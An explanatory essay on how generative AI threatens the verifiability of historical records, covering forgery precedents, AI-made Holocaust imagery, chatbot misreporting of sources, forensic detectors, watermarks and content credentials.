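# Can generative AI make the past unverifiable? Fabricated records, edited archives and the role of trusted sources

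## What does it take to verify a record of the past?

People know about most past events only through records. A record here is any document, image, recording or web page that someone uses as evidence that something happened, and verifying it means finding out whether it is reliable evidence of that event. Archivists, historians, courts and journalists have methods for doing this, some of them centuries old, and forgers have had ways to defeat them for at least as long.

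Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a short written request. It can make a photograph of a meeting that never took place, or a page of a 1931 newspaper with a story the paper never ran. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that someone makes or alters with AI so that it passes for a real recording. Most public argument about deepfakes concerns current events, such as elections and fraud. Records of the past are harder to check in one respect, because nobody can go back and look and the witnesses may be dead.

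### Authentic records and accurate ones

A record is authentic if the person named as its author made it at the time stated and nobody has tampered with it since. This is close to the definition in ISO 15489, the international standard for records management. Kastenhofer (2015) examines that definition clause by clause in *The logic of archival authenticity*. A record is accurate if its content is true. In *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records*, Duranti (2010) adds reliability, which is how far a record can stand for the fact it is about, given its author's competence and the controls on how it was written. The Society of American Archivists warns in its dictionary entry *authenticity* that authenticity alone does not make a record's content reliable.

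A record's authenticity and its accuracy do not always go together. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, an old comrade of Stalin's, died in February 1937. The only document on the cause is an authentic post-mortem report, signed by the Soviet commissar for health and three other leading doctors, which falsely gives a heart attack. He died of a gunshot, by suicide or murder, according to a Hoover Institution review of a book on Soviet falsification. In medieval England, kings and lords often granted land by word of mouth, and fires destroyed many of the charters that did exist, so clerics later wrote charters and backdated them. Kastenhofer notes that where the grant had really taken place, the forged charter was correct apart from its date.

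Checking authenticity therefore establishes less than one might hope, but it is still the natural place to start. A forged photograph of a meeting is no evidence that the meeting happened, even if it did.

### Four ways to falsify the past

A person who wants to falsify the past can fabricate a record, alter a stored one, delete one, or discredit a genuine one.

Fabrication means making a new record and passing it off as older than it is, or as evidence of an event that did not happen. In 2005 a researcher raised doubts about documents that someone had planted in the UK National Archives, which indicated that the British government had Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, assassinated. Alteration means changing an existing record, and a change made after publication or archiving is a retroactive edit. The best-known recent example in the United States is a letter of 14 April 1864 in which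 Abraham Lincoln pardoned a soldier sentenced to death for desertion. Kastenhofer reports that an amateur historian admitted to changing the year to 1865 with a fountain pen. The false date made the pardon look like one of Lincoln's last acts before he left for Ford's Theater, and the National Archives in Washington put the letter on display.

Deletion leaves nothing to examine, which makes it hard to notice unless someone already knows what ought to be there.

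A genuine record can also be discredited without being altered. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, gave the name "liar's dividend" to the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine record as fake when everyone knows that fakes are common. They point out that the false denial becomes more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by statements in which the politician called the story misinformation. When the report was in text, the false denial raised support for the politician and did better than silence or an apology. It largely failed against video. The experiments took place before realistic synthetic video was common, so video may well offer less protection against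 false denials now.

### Four ways to check

Against these stand four kinds of check: examine the content, compare copies, establish the date, and ask who vouches for the record.

An archivist who had used the Lincoln letter on tours detected the forgery in 2011 after noticing that the 5 was considerably darker than the digits around it. Style and facts can reveal a forgery as readily as ink can. In the 1350s Duke Rudolf IV of Austria commissioned a set of charters to raise his rank, among them grants supposedly from Julius Caesar and Nero. The emperor found these odd and consulted the poet Petrarch, who declared them forgeries.

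Forensic examiners exposed the Himmler documents by finding that the paper and typeface did not belong to the period. Such tests are better at refuting a document's claimed date than at confirming it, because a forger can use old paper. John Drewe, a British con man who sold hundreds of fake paintings between 1986 and 1996, chose paper and ink of the right age for his supporting documents. A digital file has no paper or ink, so the evidence for its date has to come from elsewhere, such as a dated copy held by someone else.

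Checking a record by comparing copies requires an independent copy, which is one that the person changing the record does not control. Comparison with independent copies was the main check in the Soviet case below.

Vouching for a record depends partly on its provenance, the documented history of where it came from and who has held or changed it. Drewe's fraud is a counterexample to Hilary Jenkinson's view, set out in a standard manual on archives, that with unbroken custody the possibility of forgery was "practically nil". Buyers judged Drewe's paintings more by their provenance than by their quality, so he forged invoices, letters and other records of past ownership and slipped them into the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum. Guards at archives watch for people taking things out, and archivists do not have time to inspect each item, so his papers gained the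 credibility of everything filed around them. The scheme came to light when Drewe's former wife went to the authorities, not through any check on the documents.

Kastenhofer concludes that nobody can prove a record authentic once and for all. A test can only refute a claim of authenticity or fail to refute it, so the judgment that a record is authentic remains an informed opinion.

### How much a photograph is worth

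Probability theory gives a compact answer in the likelihood ratio. Suppose a historian hears of a secret meeting and, before seeing any evidence, thinks it ten times likelier that the meeting did not happen than that it did. The odds are 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 per cent. Then a photograph of the meeting turns up. Its value as evidence depends on two quantities: how probable such a photograph would be if the meeting happened, and how probable it would be if the meeting did not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for updating is

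odds after seeing the photograph = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the photograph is 100 times more likely to exist when the meeting happened than when it didn't, it raises the odds that the meeting happened from 1:10 to 10:1, or from about 9 per cent to about 91 per cent.

Easier forgery raises the second quantity. Real meetings leave photographs about as often as before, but photographs of meetings that never happened become more common. If the ratio drops to 2, the same photograph raises the odds only from 1:10 to 1:5, a probability of about 17 per cent. The historian should still think the meeting probably did not take place. This holds even if the photograph is genuine, so a person who wants to deny the meeting gains from other people's forgeries, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

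These numbers are illustrative, and a fall from 100 to 2 is very large. If half of all real meetings of this sort leave a photograph, a ratio of 100 means that a photograph also exists for one in 200 alleged meetings that never happened, and a ratio of 2 means that one exists for one in four. Forgery on that scale is conceivable for a subject that somebody badly wants to lie about, but it is hard to imagine for a routine event such as the opening of a village post office.

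The ratio also depends on the photograph's circumstances. A picture that first appears on an anonymous account this week may have a ratio near 2. The same picture in a newspaper printed at the time, with copies in several libraries, has a far higher one, because a forger would have had to plant all those copies. Weak records can also combine into strong evidence, because the ratios of independent records multiply. Seven independent photographs with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 128, more than the single strong photograph. If one forger made all seven, they are not independent and provide little more evidence than one.

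### The Soviet precedent

The largest known campaign to alter a photographic record took place in the Soviet Union under Stalin. After the secret police arrested or shot an official, retouchers used scalpels, ink and airbrushes to remove that person from photographs before the next printing. According to David King, the British designer who documented the practice, no ministry ran the campaign. *How Photos Became a Weapon in Stalin's Great Purge* (Blakemore, 2018) quotes his description of an ad hoc system in which a quiet word to an editor was enough.

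A photograph from April 1937 shows Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police during the purge, walking beside Stalin along the Moscow-Volga Canal. NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* reports that after Yezhov was executed in 1940, retouchers replaced him with canal water. In a picture of Stalin in Siberian exile, the revolutionary Lev Kamenev was replaced with a bush. The Independent describes successive versions of a 1926 photograph of four men in Leningrad. Nikolai Antipov is missing from one published in 1940, Nikolai Shvernik is also missing from one in a 1949 biography of Stalin, and Stalin stands alone in the last. Text was also changed. On a postcard of soldiers in Petrograd in 1917, a jeweller's sign advertising watches was altered to read "Struggle for your rights".

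Photographs were removed as well as altered. King visited Moscow in 1970 to collect pictures for a magazine and asked for photographs of Leon Trotsky, a leader of the revolution whom Stalin had exiled and later had murdered. *The Commissar Vanishes* (Index on Censorship, 2017) reprints his account of the archive's boxes for the letter T, which held hundreds of photographs of Tolstoy, Turgenev and other famous Russians but none of Trotsky. Private copies were also at risk, because owning a picture of a condemned person was dangerous. The artist Alexander Rodchenko designed a book on Soviet Uzbekistan in 1934. *The Man Who Saved History* (Poynor, 1998) describes how King opened Rodchenko's own copy fifty years later and found that the artist had covered the faces of purged officials with ink.

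Earlier Soviet propaganda made it possible to expose the retouching. In the 1920s and 1930s the Communist International, Moscow's organisation for foreign communist parties, had sent enormous quantities of photographs, magazines and books to the West. Tate, which now holds King's collection, explains that the organisation had no means of doctoring or destroying this material when the people in it fell from favour. King bought it from second-hand bookshops, news agencies and private owners. In Judy Groves's interview *How David King Became a Collector* (2003), he said that the airbrushed versions came mostly from Soviet sources and the most interesting finds from the West. He compared the versions side by side and published the results in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997).

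Comparing two prints can prove that somebody changed something, but showing which print came first also requires a date or a history of ownership. King often had both. For example, a print that left Moscow in the 1920s could not contain the edits of 1939.

This method exposes a fake only when an original becomes available, so nobody knows how many fakes went undetected. According to the Hoover Institution review, researchers would doubtless have accepted a retouched version if it had been the only one to survive. The exposure also came some sixty years after the purge, too late for most of the people the false pictures had misled.

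### What generative AI changes

In January 2024 Shapiro and Mattmann (2024), in *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, an essay in the New York Times, argued that society would probably learn to cope with fake news of the present and that the past was in more danger. Jacob Shapiro studies political conflict and Chris Mattmann information retrieval. Their reasoning turns on watermarks, imperceptible marks in a digital file that allow people to trace its origin. As new material comes to carry watermarks, people will learn to distrust whatever has none. Everything made before watermarking has none. Old records would thus become easier to doubt just as forged old records became easier to make, and the essay imagines compromising photographs of historical figures, altered stories in old newspapers and changed names on property deeds. All of this had been done before, the authors grant, but countering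 it is much harder once near-perfect fakes cost almost nothing. (Their remedy is to fix time-stamped versions of existing archives now, for later comparison.)

Soviet retouching took skilled staff, and Drewe needed period paper and a painter. A person with an image generator needs none of these, and can produce a thousand variants as easily as one. Cheaper forgery also makes it easier to fabricate supporting context, which matters more for verification. *The Rise of Artificial History* (Forman and Neikrie, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which Russian claims about a Nazi Ukraine arrive with many invented first-hand accounts and testimony. This would be like the case above, with one forger posing as seven independent witnesses. The paper's actual examples are milder. One is a YouTube channel of mock newsreels, some in the voice of Walter Cronkite, made for fans of a video game in which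 Germany won the Second World War. The channel shows how good the imitation can be, but it isn't evidence that anyone mistook it for history.

An image or text generator does not give its user permission to write to an archive or control over the copies that other people already hold. Drewe gained access to the Tate's files through donations and forged references, and altering the Lincoln letter required a pen and access to the reading room. Shapiro and Mattmann cite Slovenia, which in 1992 erased over 18,000 people, many of them Roma, from its registry of residents and in many cases destroyed their papers. The officials needed no skill in forgery because they controlled the register. Generative AI has made it much easier to fabricate or discredit records, but altering or deleting them still depends largely on access.

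Historians had already answered this kind of alarm. Writing for the American Historical Association, Abe Gibson (2021) observed that the printing press and the photograph had each made people fear for historical evidence, and even for testimony itself, and that the fear proved wrong each time. He still worried about what neo-Nazis might do with deepfakes. The history of earlier technologies is also less reassuring in detail. In the 1860s, photographers sold portraits that appeared to show the ghosts of dead relatives in the background, and people believed the ghosts were real (Taylor, 2026, *When Photographs Lie*). Forgeries have often remained in use after being exposed. Petrarch recognised the Austrian charters as forgeries, but a later emperor still made them law in 1453. Nazi propagandists used the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the supposed minutes of a Jewish conspiracy, even though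 the text had been exposed as a plagiarised forgery in 1921.

Gibson's precedents support a narrower claim, that photographs and printed documents remained usable as evidence even though anyone with the skill could fake them. One reason is that the press and the camera also produced many genuine records and spread them widely, which is how King found material on Trotsky in Western junk shops. Generative AI makes fakes easier to produce without adding any genuine record of the past, so its critics have some grounds for thinking that these precedents apply less well to it.

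## How convincing are AI-made historical records, and can anyone tell?

Fabricated photographs of Nazi concentration camps started to appear on social media in the spring of 2025. Hamburg memorial historian Iris Groschek said they were common by the end of that year, with a new one going up every minute on some sites (CBS News, 2026, *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day*). Such material is called AI slop, meaning content made cheaply and in bulk with generative AI. Much of it seems to be made carelessly by people who want clicks, so it understates what the tools can do but gives a fair picture of what readers come across.

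### Fake photographs of the camps

Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), published in September 2026 by the foundation that runs Hamburg's memorials, analysed 100 Facebook posts about concentration camps, half of them images and half videos, from between 1 June and 7 August. Possin first took every available post about Neuengamme, the camp in Hamburg, then added others from Facebook's suggestions and general searches for concentration camps, making some effort to keep a few busy accounts from dominating. The posts came from 60 accounts, including Forgotten Chapters and Backroads of History.

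The sample is not random and contains only AI-made posts, so it cannot show what share of the Holocaust material on Facebook is fake. It also leaves out any fakes that fooled the collector.

Most of the posts imitate historical evidence. Sixty-one are in black and white and seven in sepia. About half look like press photographs, and more than a third, including most of the videos, have the polished lighting of a feature film. Only 9 per cent imitate a worn archive print, with grain and frayed edges. The captions add to the effect. Over four-fifths name a place, more than half describe a particular event such as a liberation, and 16 per cent tell the story of a named prisoner. Possin could not say whether all these prisoners existed.

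Someone who knows the subject would notice a lot wrong. Prisoners speak English in 16 per cent of the videos and German in only 4 per cent. Grateful prisoners with their liberators appear in 28 per cent of the posts, and dead or badly injured prisoners in 11 per cent. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the camps more than they play them down. The posts also show signs of haste, as about a quarter have a caption that looks copied, sometimes with the text of Facebook's "See less" button still at the end.

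Meta, which owns Facebook, had labelled 26 of the 50 images as AI-generated but only 8 of the 50 videos. Some accounts labelled their own posts, but 56 of the 100 posts had no label from either Meta or the account. Readers pointed out the use of AI on a fifth of the posts. None of the posts went viral. The median post got 115 likes and the most popular got 2,307. Possin thinks the danger lies in how many such posts there are.

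The memorials had already protested. On 13 January 2026 German memorial sites, museums and archives, among them Buchenwald, Dachau and the Arolsen Archives, signed an open letter to the platforms, Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). It attributes the images to two groups: content farms that live on advertising revenue, and people who want to dilute the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. The signatories want platforms to

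- act against such content without waiting for users to report it,
- let users report it as misinformation,
- stop the accounts responsible from earning money,
- label all AI-generated content and remove whatever breaks that rule, and
- work with memorials and archives on detection.

They also warn that users increasingly doubt authentic documents, but they provide no measurements of this. Whether fakes change what people remember and believe is a separate empirical question.

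Germany's government backed the demand, according to CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*. Groschek told AFP, the French news agency, that TikTok had replied and promised to stop paying such accounts, but none of the American companies had replied. Meta has told the BBC that it removed some accounts for impersonation but that the fabricated photographs do not breach its policies, according to Jewish News' *Facebook STILL hosting fake AI Holocaust images months after Meta alerted*.

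In April 2025 the Australian fact-checking service AAP FactCheck tested how easily people can make such pictures with several of the most popular free image generators. *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025) reports that a text request produced a realistic picture of Adolf Hitler and Winston Churchill in a warm embrace within seconds. Wise doesn't name the tools or give the number of attempts, so the test shows that such pictures were easy to get but not how often the tools blocked requests. Many tools block words such as "Hitler" or "Holocaust". Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs a research group on digital Holocaust memory, sees a danger in that too, because heavy filtering of one event could make it disappear from a medium that covers every other event.

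AAP also collected examples from Facebook, including a picture supposedly of the liberation of Auschwitz that shows well-fed, well-clothed prisoners. Genuine photographs from 1945 show that this is wrong, but a person who had seen only pictures like this one could not tell.

### Chatbots that misreport sources

Chatbots can also mislead people about the past by describing real sources wrongly, which leaves no fabricated record to examine. Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, an essay for the Royal Historical Society, gives the example of *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), an antisemitic children's book of 1938. Its exact date matters to historians because German policy towards Jews grew rapidly more radical during that year, so Waddington asked ChatGPT for it.

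ChatGPT's first answer named Julius Streicher as the book's author, but Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote it. After Waddington corrected this, the same session produced a reference to the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Waddington looked up the entry and found it was real. A later session produced the opposite answer, that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. A third produced a link, described as a scholarly resource, to a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

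Waddington already knew the material and so caught all of this. A student might have come away with the wrong author and no diary reference. In another test, Google's Gemini attributed a passage of *Mein Kampf* to a book by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and added a plausible interpretation. One historian noticed these mistakes, so we can't estimate an error rate from them.

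In September 2023, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (*High-Risk Memories?*, 2026) put 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots in three languages, producing 666 answers. Even the best combination of chatbot and language agreed fully with historians' accounts only about half the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that rate is now mainly of historical interest. The chatbots did better on the Holocaust in general, and on the well-known massacre at Babyn Yar, than on lesser-known killings, and this pattern may persist in newer models. Politik & Kultur's *Das mnemonische Paradoxon* uses the term "routine Holocaust distortion" for errors of this kind, which arise from ordinary questions without any intent to deceive.

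Such errors don't change the records themselves. Goebbels's diary still contains the entry, and the title page of *Der Giftpilz* still names Hiemer. But readers are less likely to find this evidence if they stop at the AI's answer instead of opening the source.

### What people can spot

People are bad at recognising AI-generated images from the picture alone. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran an online test in which 165 participants each sorted 20 images into real and AI-generated. They averaged 54 per cent correct, when guessing would have given about 50, and improved little with practice. Pavão had chosen difficult cases, mostly portraits. Participants spent about seven seconds on each image, which is less than a historian would spend but probably more than someone scrolling through Facebook.

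Expert readers of old prose did not do much better in a small study that bears directly on historical records. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a language model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, some 136,000 of them, mostly British. Ordinary chatbots tend to give themselves away in historical writing by using ideas from later periods. A model without any later text in its training data is much less likely to do so. (The purpose was to study nineteenth-century thought, not to forge it.)

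Two English scholars familiar with nineteenth-century literature then read 20 paragraphs, classified each as written by a human or a machine, and gave their reasons. Ten were genuine, ranging from Dickens and Trollope to parliamentary reports, and the model had written the other ten.

One scholar recognised all ten machine-written paragraphs, while the other took four of them for genuine. More surprisingly, each scholar mistook four or five of the ten genuine paragraphs for machine-written ones, a combined error rate of 45 per cent (9 of 20 judgements). The scholar who recognised all ten was only 2 to 2.5 times more likely to label a paragraph "machine" when it was machine-written than when it was genuine. For the other scholar, this likelihood ratio was between 1.2 and 1.5, so a "machine" verdict was almost useless as evidence.

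One scholar rejected a passage of Trollope as bad writing that mimicked a familiar cadence. The other rejected a passage of Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a term from the early days of Amazon, though the phrase was in use in the nineteenth century. The same scholar accepted a machine-written paragraph on parish life, commenting, "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian." That paragraph even contained stray asterisks, which the model had probably picked up from badly scanned books.

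Grigorian and Yaghoobian call this a crisis of authenticity and argue that generative models have unsettled the cues scholars rely on. Their experiment, with two participants, is too small to show that, and it was designed to collect reasoning rather than measure error rates. It also had no comparison group. Knowing that a test contains fakes makes people suspicious, so the same scholars might have rejected just as much genuine Trollope in 2015 if someone had told them that half the passages were pastiche.

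The task also ruled out looking things up, as a historian normally would. A search for the Dickens sentence would have found it in old editions within a minute. The parish paragraph cites a treatise on agriculture by a Dr D'Arblay, and a library catalogue would help show whether that book exists.

Historians at the memorials check when a picture appeared and who is behind it, which doesn't depend on spotting flaws such as extra fingers. Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* describes two of their checks. Mareike Kelzenberg of the Sandbostel memorial assumes an image is not AI slop if it was already online before 2023. The other check uses a Facebook feature that lists a page's previous names. It shows that Whispers of History, which promises true stories from the darkest chapters of the past, began in March 2024 as Indah Setiani and then became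 History Teller.

### How a forensic detector works

Software can find traces that people cannot see, and these traces depend on how generators make pictures. Meier (2025) explains the usual method, called diffusion, in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence department. Developers add random noise to a huge number of training images, step by step, and train a model to remove it. The finished model can then start from pure noise and remove it until a picture emerges, guided by a written request.

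Many generators do this on a compressed version of the picture, because that takes less computation. A decoder then expands the compressed version into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other rebuilds it. Every image these generators produce has therefore passed through a decoder.

Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, studied a class of detectors that exploit this. The detector sends an image through the autoencoder and compares the copy with the original. A generated image hardly changes, since it came out of the decoder in the first place. A camera photograph changes more. Pandey expresses the comparison as a score,

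score = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

where v is the image, R(v) is its copy after the round trip, and φ is a list of numbers with which a separate vision model describes an image. The cosine is close to 1 when the two descriptions nearly agree, so a high score means that the image barely changed and probably came from a generator.

This works very well, but only with the right decoder. Pandey tested four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, setting the threshold so that 5 per cent of genuine photographs would be wrongly flagged. The exact decoder for each version detected between 94 and 100 per cent of its images, while nearly identical decoders from the same family detected between 7 and 42 per cent. Someone checking a picture of unknown origin cannot know which decoder to try, and the makers of many commercial generators do not publish theirs.

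Pandey also trained a detector on photographs and their autoencoder copies, which makes it less dependent on an exact match. Resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG lowered this detector's detection rate by 19 to 27 percentage points, as did a mild blur. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which contains the traces the detector relies on. Social media platforms routinely resize and compress images.

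Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag genuine old photographs as AI-made. Old photographs are often soft and grainy, and the copies online are usually compressed scans of prints. An autoencoder copy is also a little softer than its original, so a detector can learn to treat softness as a sign of AI. Pandey prevented this by including blurred genuine photographs in the training data. Without them, false alarms on degraded photographs rose to between 13 and 40 per cent. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) found a similar effect with another method. Before a correction, one common form of compression shifted the scores of genuine images towards "generated" and left those of generated images almost unchanged.

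Forged documents can also be hard to detect. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy images, such as posters and screenshots, made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Blur made little difference to the strongest detector, but compression and lower resolution weakened it. A forged newspaper page would probably reach most readers as a compressed, low-resolution image. A forger can also print the page and scan the print, which replaces every pixel.

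### Accuracy on pictures from real disputes

Accuracy figures from the developers of AI-image detectors can be misleading. Pandey found that in Chameleon, a widely used collection of test images from the web, every genuine image is 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A detector could get a nearly perfect score by measuring the width.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated in public, most of them in connection with news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers confirmed each fake from a creator's admission, the original photograph, a watermark or a published investigation. Yu and colleagues then tested 24 systems on the collection: ten dedicated visual detectors, six language models adapted for forensic work, and eight general-purpose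 models such as Gemini and GPT.

The visual detectors caught 28 per cent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the photographs. One of them, PE-518, had averaged 95 per cent on eight earlier collections but scored 61 here, on a measure that weights fakes and photographs equally and gives 50 for guessing. The general-purpose models did better, catching 52 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 6 per cent of the photographs. Adding a second detector helps less than one might hope, because many systems miss the same images. Of the 600 fakes, 222 were each judged genuine by at least three-quarters of the 24 systems.

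Part of the general-purpose models' advantage comes from information about the events pictured. The Chinese model Kimi flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Some of the advantage comes from watermarks and captions. When Yu and colleagues cropped both out of 12 posts, these models' detection rate on those posts fell by 45 percentage points. Some of the fakes, or articles debunking them, may also have been in the models' training data. These aids are unlikely to help much with an unknown photograph of an obscure event in 1931.

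Small edits were the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues had both the original and edited versions of 20 images, and most systems accepted both versions of 17 of them. One pair came from a Chinese fire-safety case, where somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as if a hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems accepted the original and rejected the edit. Soviet retouchers made the same kind of change when they replaced Yezhov with canal water in a photograph.

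All of these results concern fakes that somebody had already exposed. Unnoticed fakes may well be harder to detect, and nobody can collect them for a test.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Even a much better detector would produce more false alarms than correct detections when fakes are rare. Suppose an archive holds a million photographs, of which 1,000 are fakes, and its detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine photographs. It would flag 950 fakes, along with 19,980 of the 999,000 genuine photographs. Fewer than one in twenty of the 20,930 flagged photographs would be fake.

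When fakes are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the photographs it flags. Suppose it flags 95% of fakes and 2% of real photographs, and 1 photograph in 1,000 is fake. A flag multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by 47.5 (95 divided by 2), which raises them from 1:999 to about 1:21. About 21 of every 22 flagged photographs are therefore real. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

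The table applies the same calculation to rates that Yu and colleagues measured. B-Free scored best overall among the visual detectors in their test, and Gemini-3.8-Flash scored best among all 24 systems. FakeVLM, a forensic language model, caught the most fakes.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flagged photographs that are fake |
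|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 95% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.57% | 600 | 15,684 | 3.7% |
| B-Free | 36.33% | 3.13% | 363 | 31,269 | 1.1% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.53% | 665 | 494,805 | 0.1% |

The figures in the last three rows are rough estimates. Gemini's false-alarm rate is based on ten mistakes on 638 photographs, which were not chosen to resemble an archive of old scans. The rate could be much higher on such an archive.

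A single disputed picture is much more likely to be fake than a typical picture in an archive, so a detector's flag is more likely to be correct. If a historian thinks a picture is as likely as not to be fake, a flag from Gemini raises the probability to about 97 per cent. A pass lowers it only to 29 per cent, because Gemini misses two fakes in five. A detector can therefore strengthen the case against a suspect picture, but it can't reliably clear one. Searching an archive for fakes this way is impractical unless someone has time to examine thousands of false alarms. Forgers can also test their fakes on the detector and publish only those that pass.

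### Watermarks and signed histories

Developers have tried to avoid the guesswork by having AI tools mark their own output. When a Google tool generates or edits an image, a neural network adds a watermark called SynthID by changing pixel values across the whole picture, too slightly for the eye to notice. A second network, trained to recognise the pattern, can later test for it. Google designed the watermark to survive cropping, colour changes and ordinary compression, so it holds up better on social media than the accidental traces that forensic detectors use.

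A positive result is strong evidence that a tool with SynthID processed the picture. A negative result is much less useful because many generators don't add the mark, including some that people can run on their own computers, and heavy degradation or redrawing the image with a second generator can erase it. Visible marks are even rarer in the Hamburg collection, where Possin found an AI company's watermark on 13 of the 50 videos and only one of the 50 images.

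Content Credentials instead record where a file came from, whether or not AI was involved. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

1. A camera or editing program writes a statement about the file, such as the device, the time and the changes made.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string that changes if any part of the image changes, and adds this to the statement.
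3. It signs the statement with a secret digital key. A certificate links the key to a company or other organisation.
4. Each later program that supports the standard can add its own signed statement, which refers back to the earlier ones.
5. A viewer's software checks the signatures and computes the hash again. If someone has altered the image without recording it, the two hashes do not match.

A valid credential shows that the holder of a certain key made a certain statement about this exact file, but not that the statement is true. A camera that attaches credentials will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a fake on a computer screen.

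The more common problem is a missing credential. The credential is usually stored as data attached to the file, and a screenshot does not copy that data. Many platforms also strip it when a user uploads a picture. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) want the companies to end this practice. A forger can strip the data too, so a missing credential is weak evidence of whether a picture is genuine.

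Old records have no watermarks, as Shapiro and Mattmann pointed out, and no credentials, so checking for either can't distinguish them from a fake whose generator adds neither. An archive can now sign its scan of an old print, which protects the scan from later tampering and shows that the archive vouches for it. But the print could already have been a forgery when it arrived, like the papers Drewe slipped into the Tate.

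### "AI was used" does not mean "it did not happen"

Even a clear test result establishes only how someone made or processed a file, but the dispute is usually about an event.

In March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, a sharp photograph spread online that showed a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. Some news outlets published it. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes how AFP's fact-checkers examined the image. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, and the image contained a SynthID watermark. Someone with only that evidence would conclude that the image was a fake.

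But the scene appears to have been real. A video of it had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite images confirmed the location. The date also fitted reports that Kuwait had shot down three American planes by mistake. AFP then found an earlier, blurry but otherwise identical copy of the photograph on the messaging service Telegram, which AI detection tools classed as genuine. Somebody had apparently used Google's AI to sharpen a real picture, and the software had added details missing from the original.

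Such changes can mislead people about what happened. A picture of a fire near the airport at Erbil in Iraq also had a SynthID watermark, and the original showed a much smaller fire at the same place. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, someone used AI to enhance a grainy frame from a genuine video of the shooting, and some viewers of the enhanced image mistook the phone in Pretti's hand for a weapon.

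A watermark cannot distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one. In July 2026, CBC's *Fact check* (2026) reported that a new photograph of Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had been "edited or generated using Google AI". The difference mattered because Khamenei had not appeared in public since February, but the finding did not establish which it was. Meier's examples of older retouching include a First World War photograph of Australian soldiers at Passchendaele with a doctored sky, which does not lead people to doubt that the battle took place.

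The same confusion can be used to discredit a genuine picture. Alimardani and Rigot report that in April 2024 unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then circulated the result as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin traced it to the original photograph, but the altered version kept circulating. Putting a genuine photograph through a Google tool would have a similar effect with less effort, because the copy would carry a real watermark.

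People made both mistakes with two pictures from the Iranian town of Minab. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a school there, and Iranian authorities said about 170 people were killed. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opponents of the regime abroad immediately called it AI-generated. According to Alimardani and Rigot, later verification showed that the photograph was authentic.

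Another picture, this one fake, showed people leaning over the children's body bags. A British member of parliament was among those who shared it. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in media forensics, told the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact that several of the shrouds carried identical portraits and that some background figures had impossible limbs. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the image "symbolically", to reflect the scale of the tragedy.

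Someone who dismissed the real picture as AI-generated would have been wrong about the graves too, whereas someone who trusted the fake would at least have been right that children had died. But a fake can do harm even when it depicts a real tragedy. Alimardani and Rigot give an example from Iran, where the regime killed protesters in January 2026. Guards searched phones at checkpoints, and few genuine pictures got out. In April a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the killings. Fact-checkers exposed it, and in Alimardani and Rigot's view this gave the regime an argument for treating all the evidence as suspect. The genuine evidence included photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz, which showed only the ground because it was too dangerous for the photographer to raise the phone any higher.

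## Can published or archived pages be rewritten after the fact?

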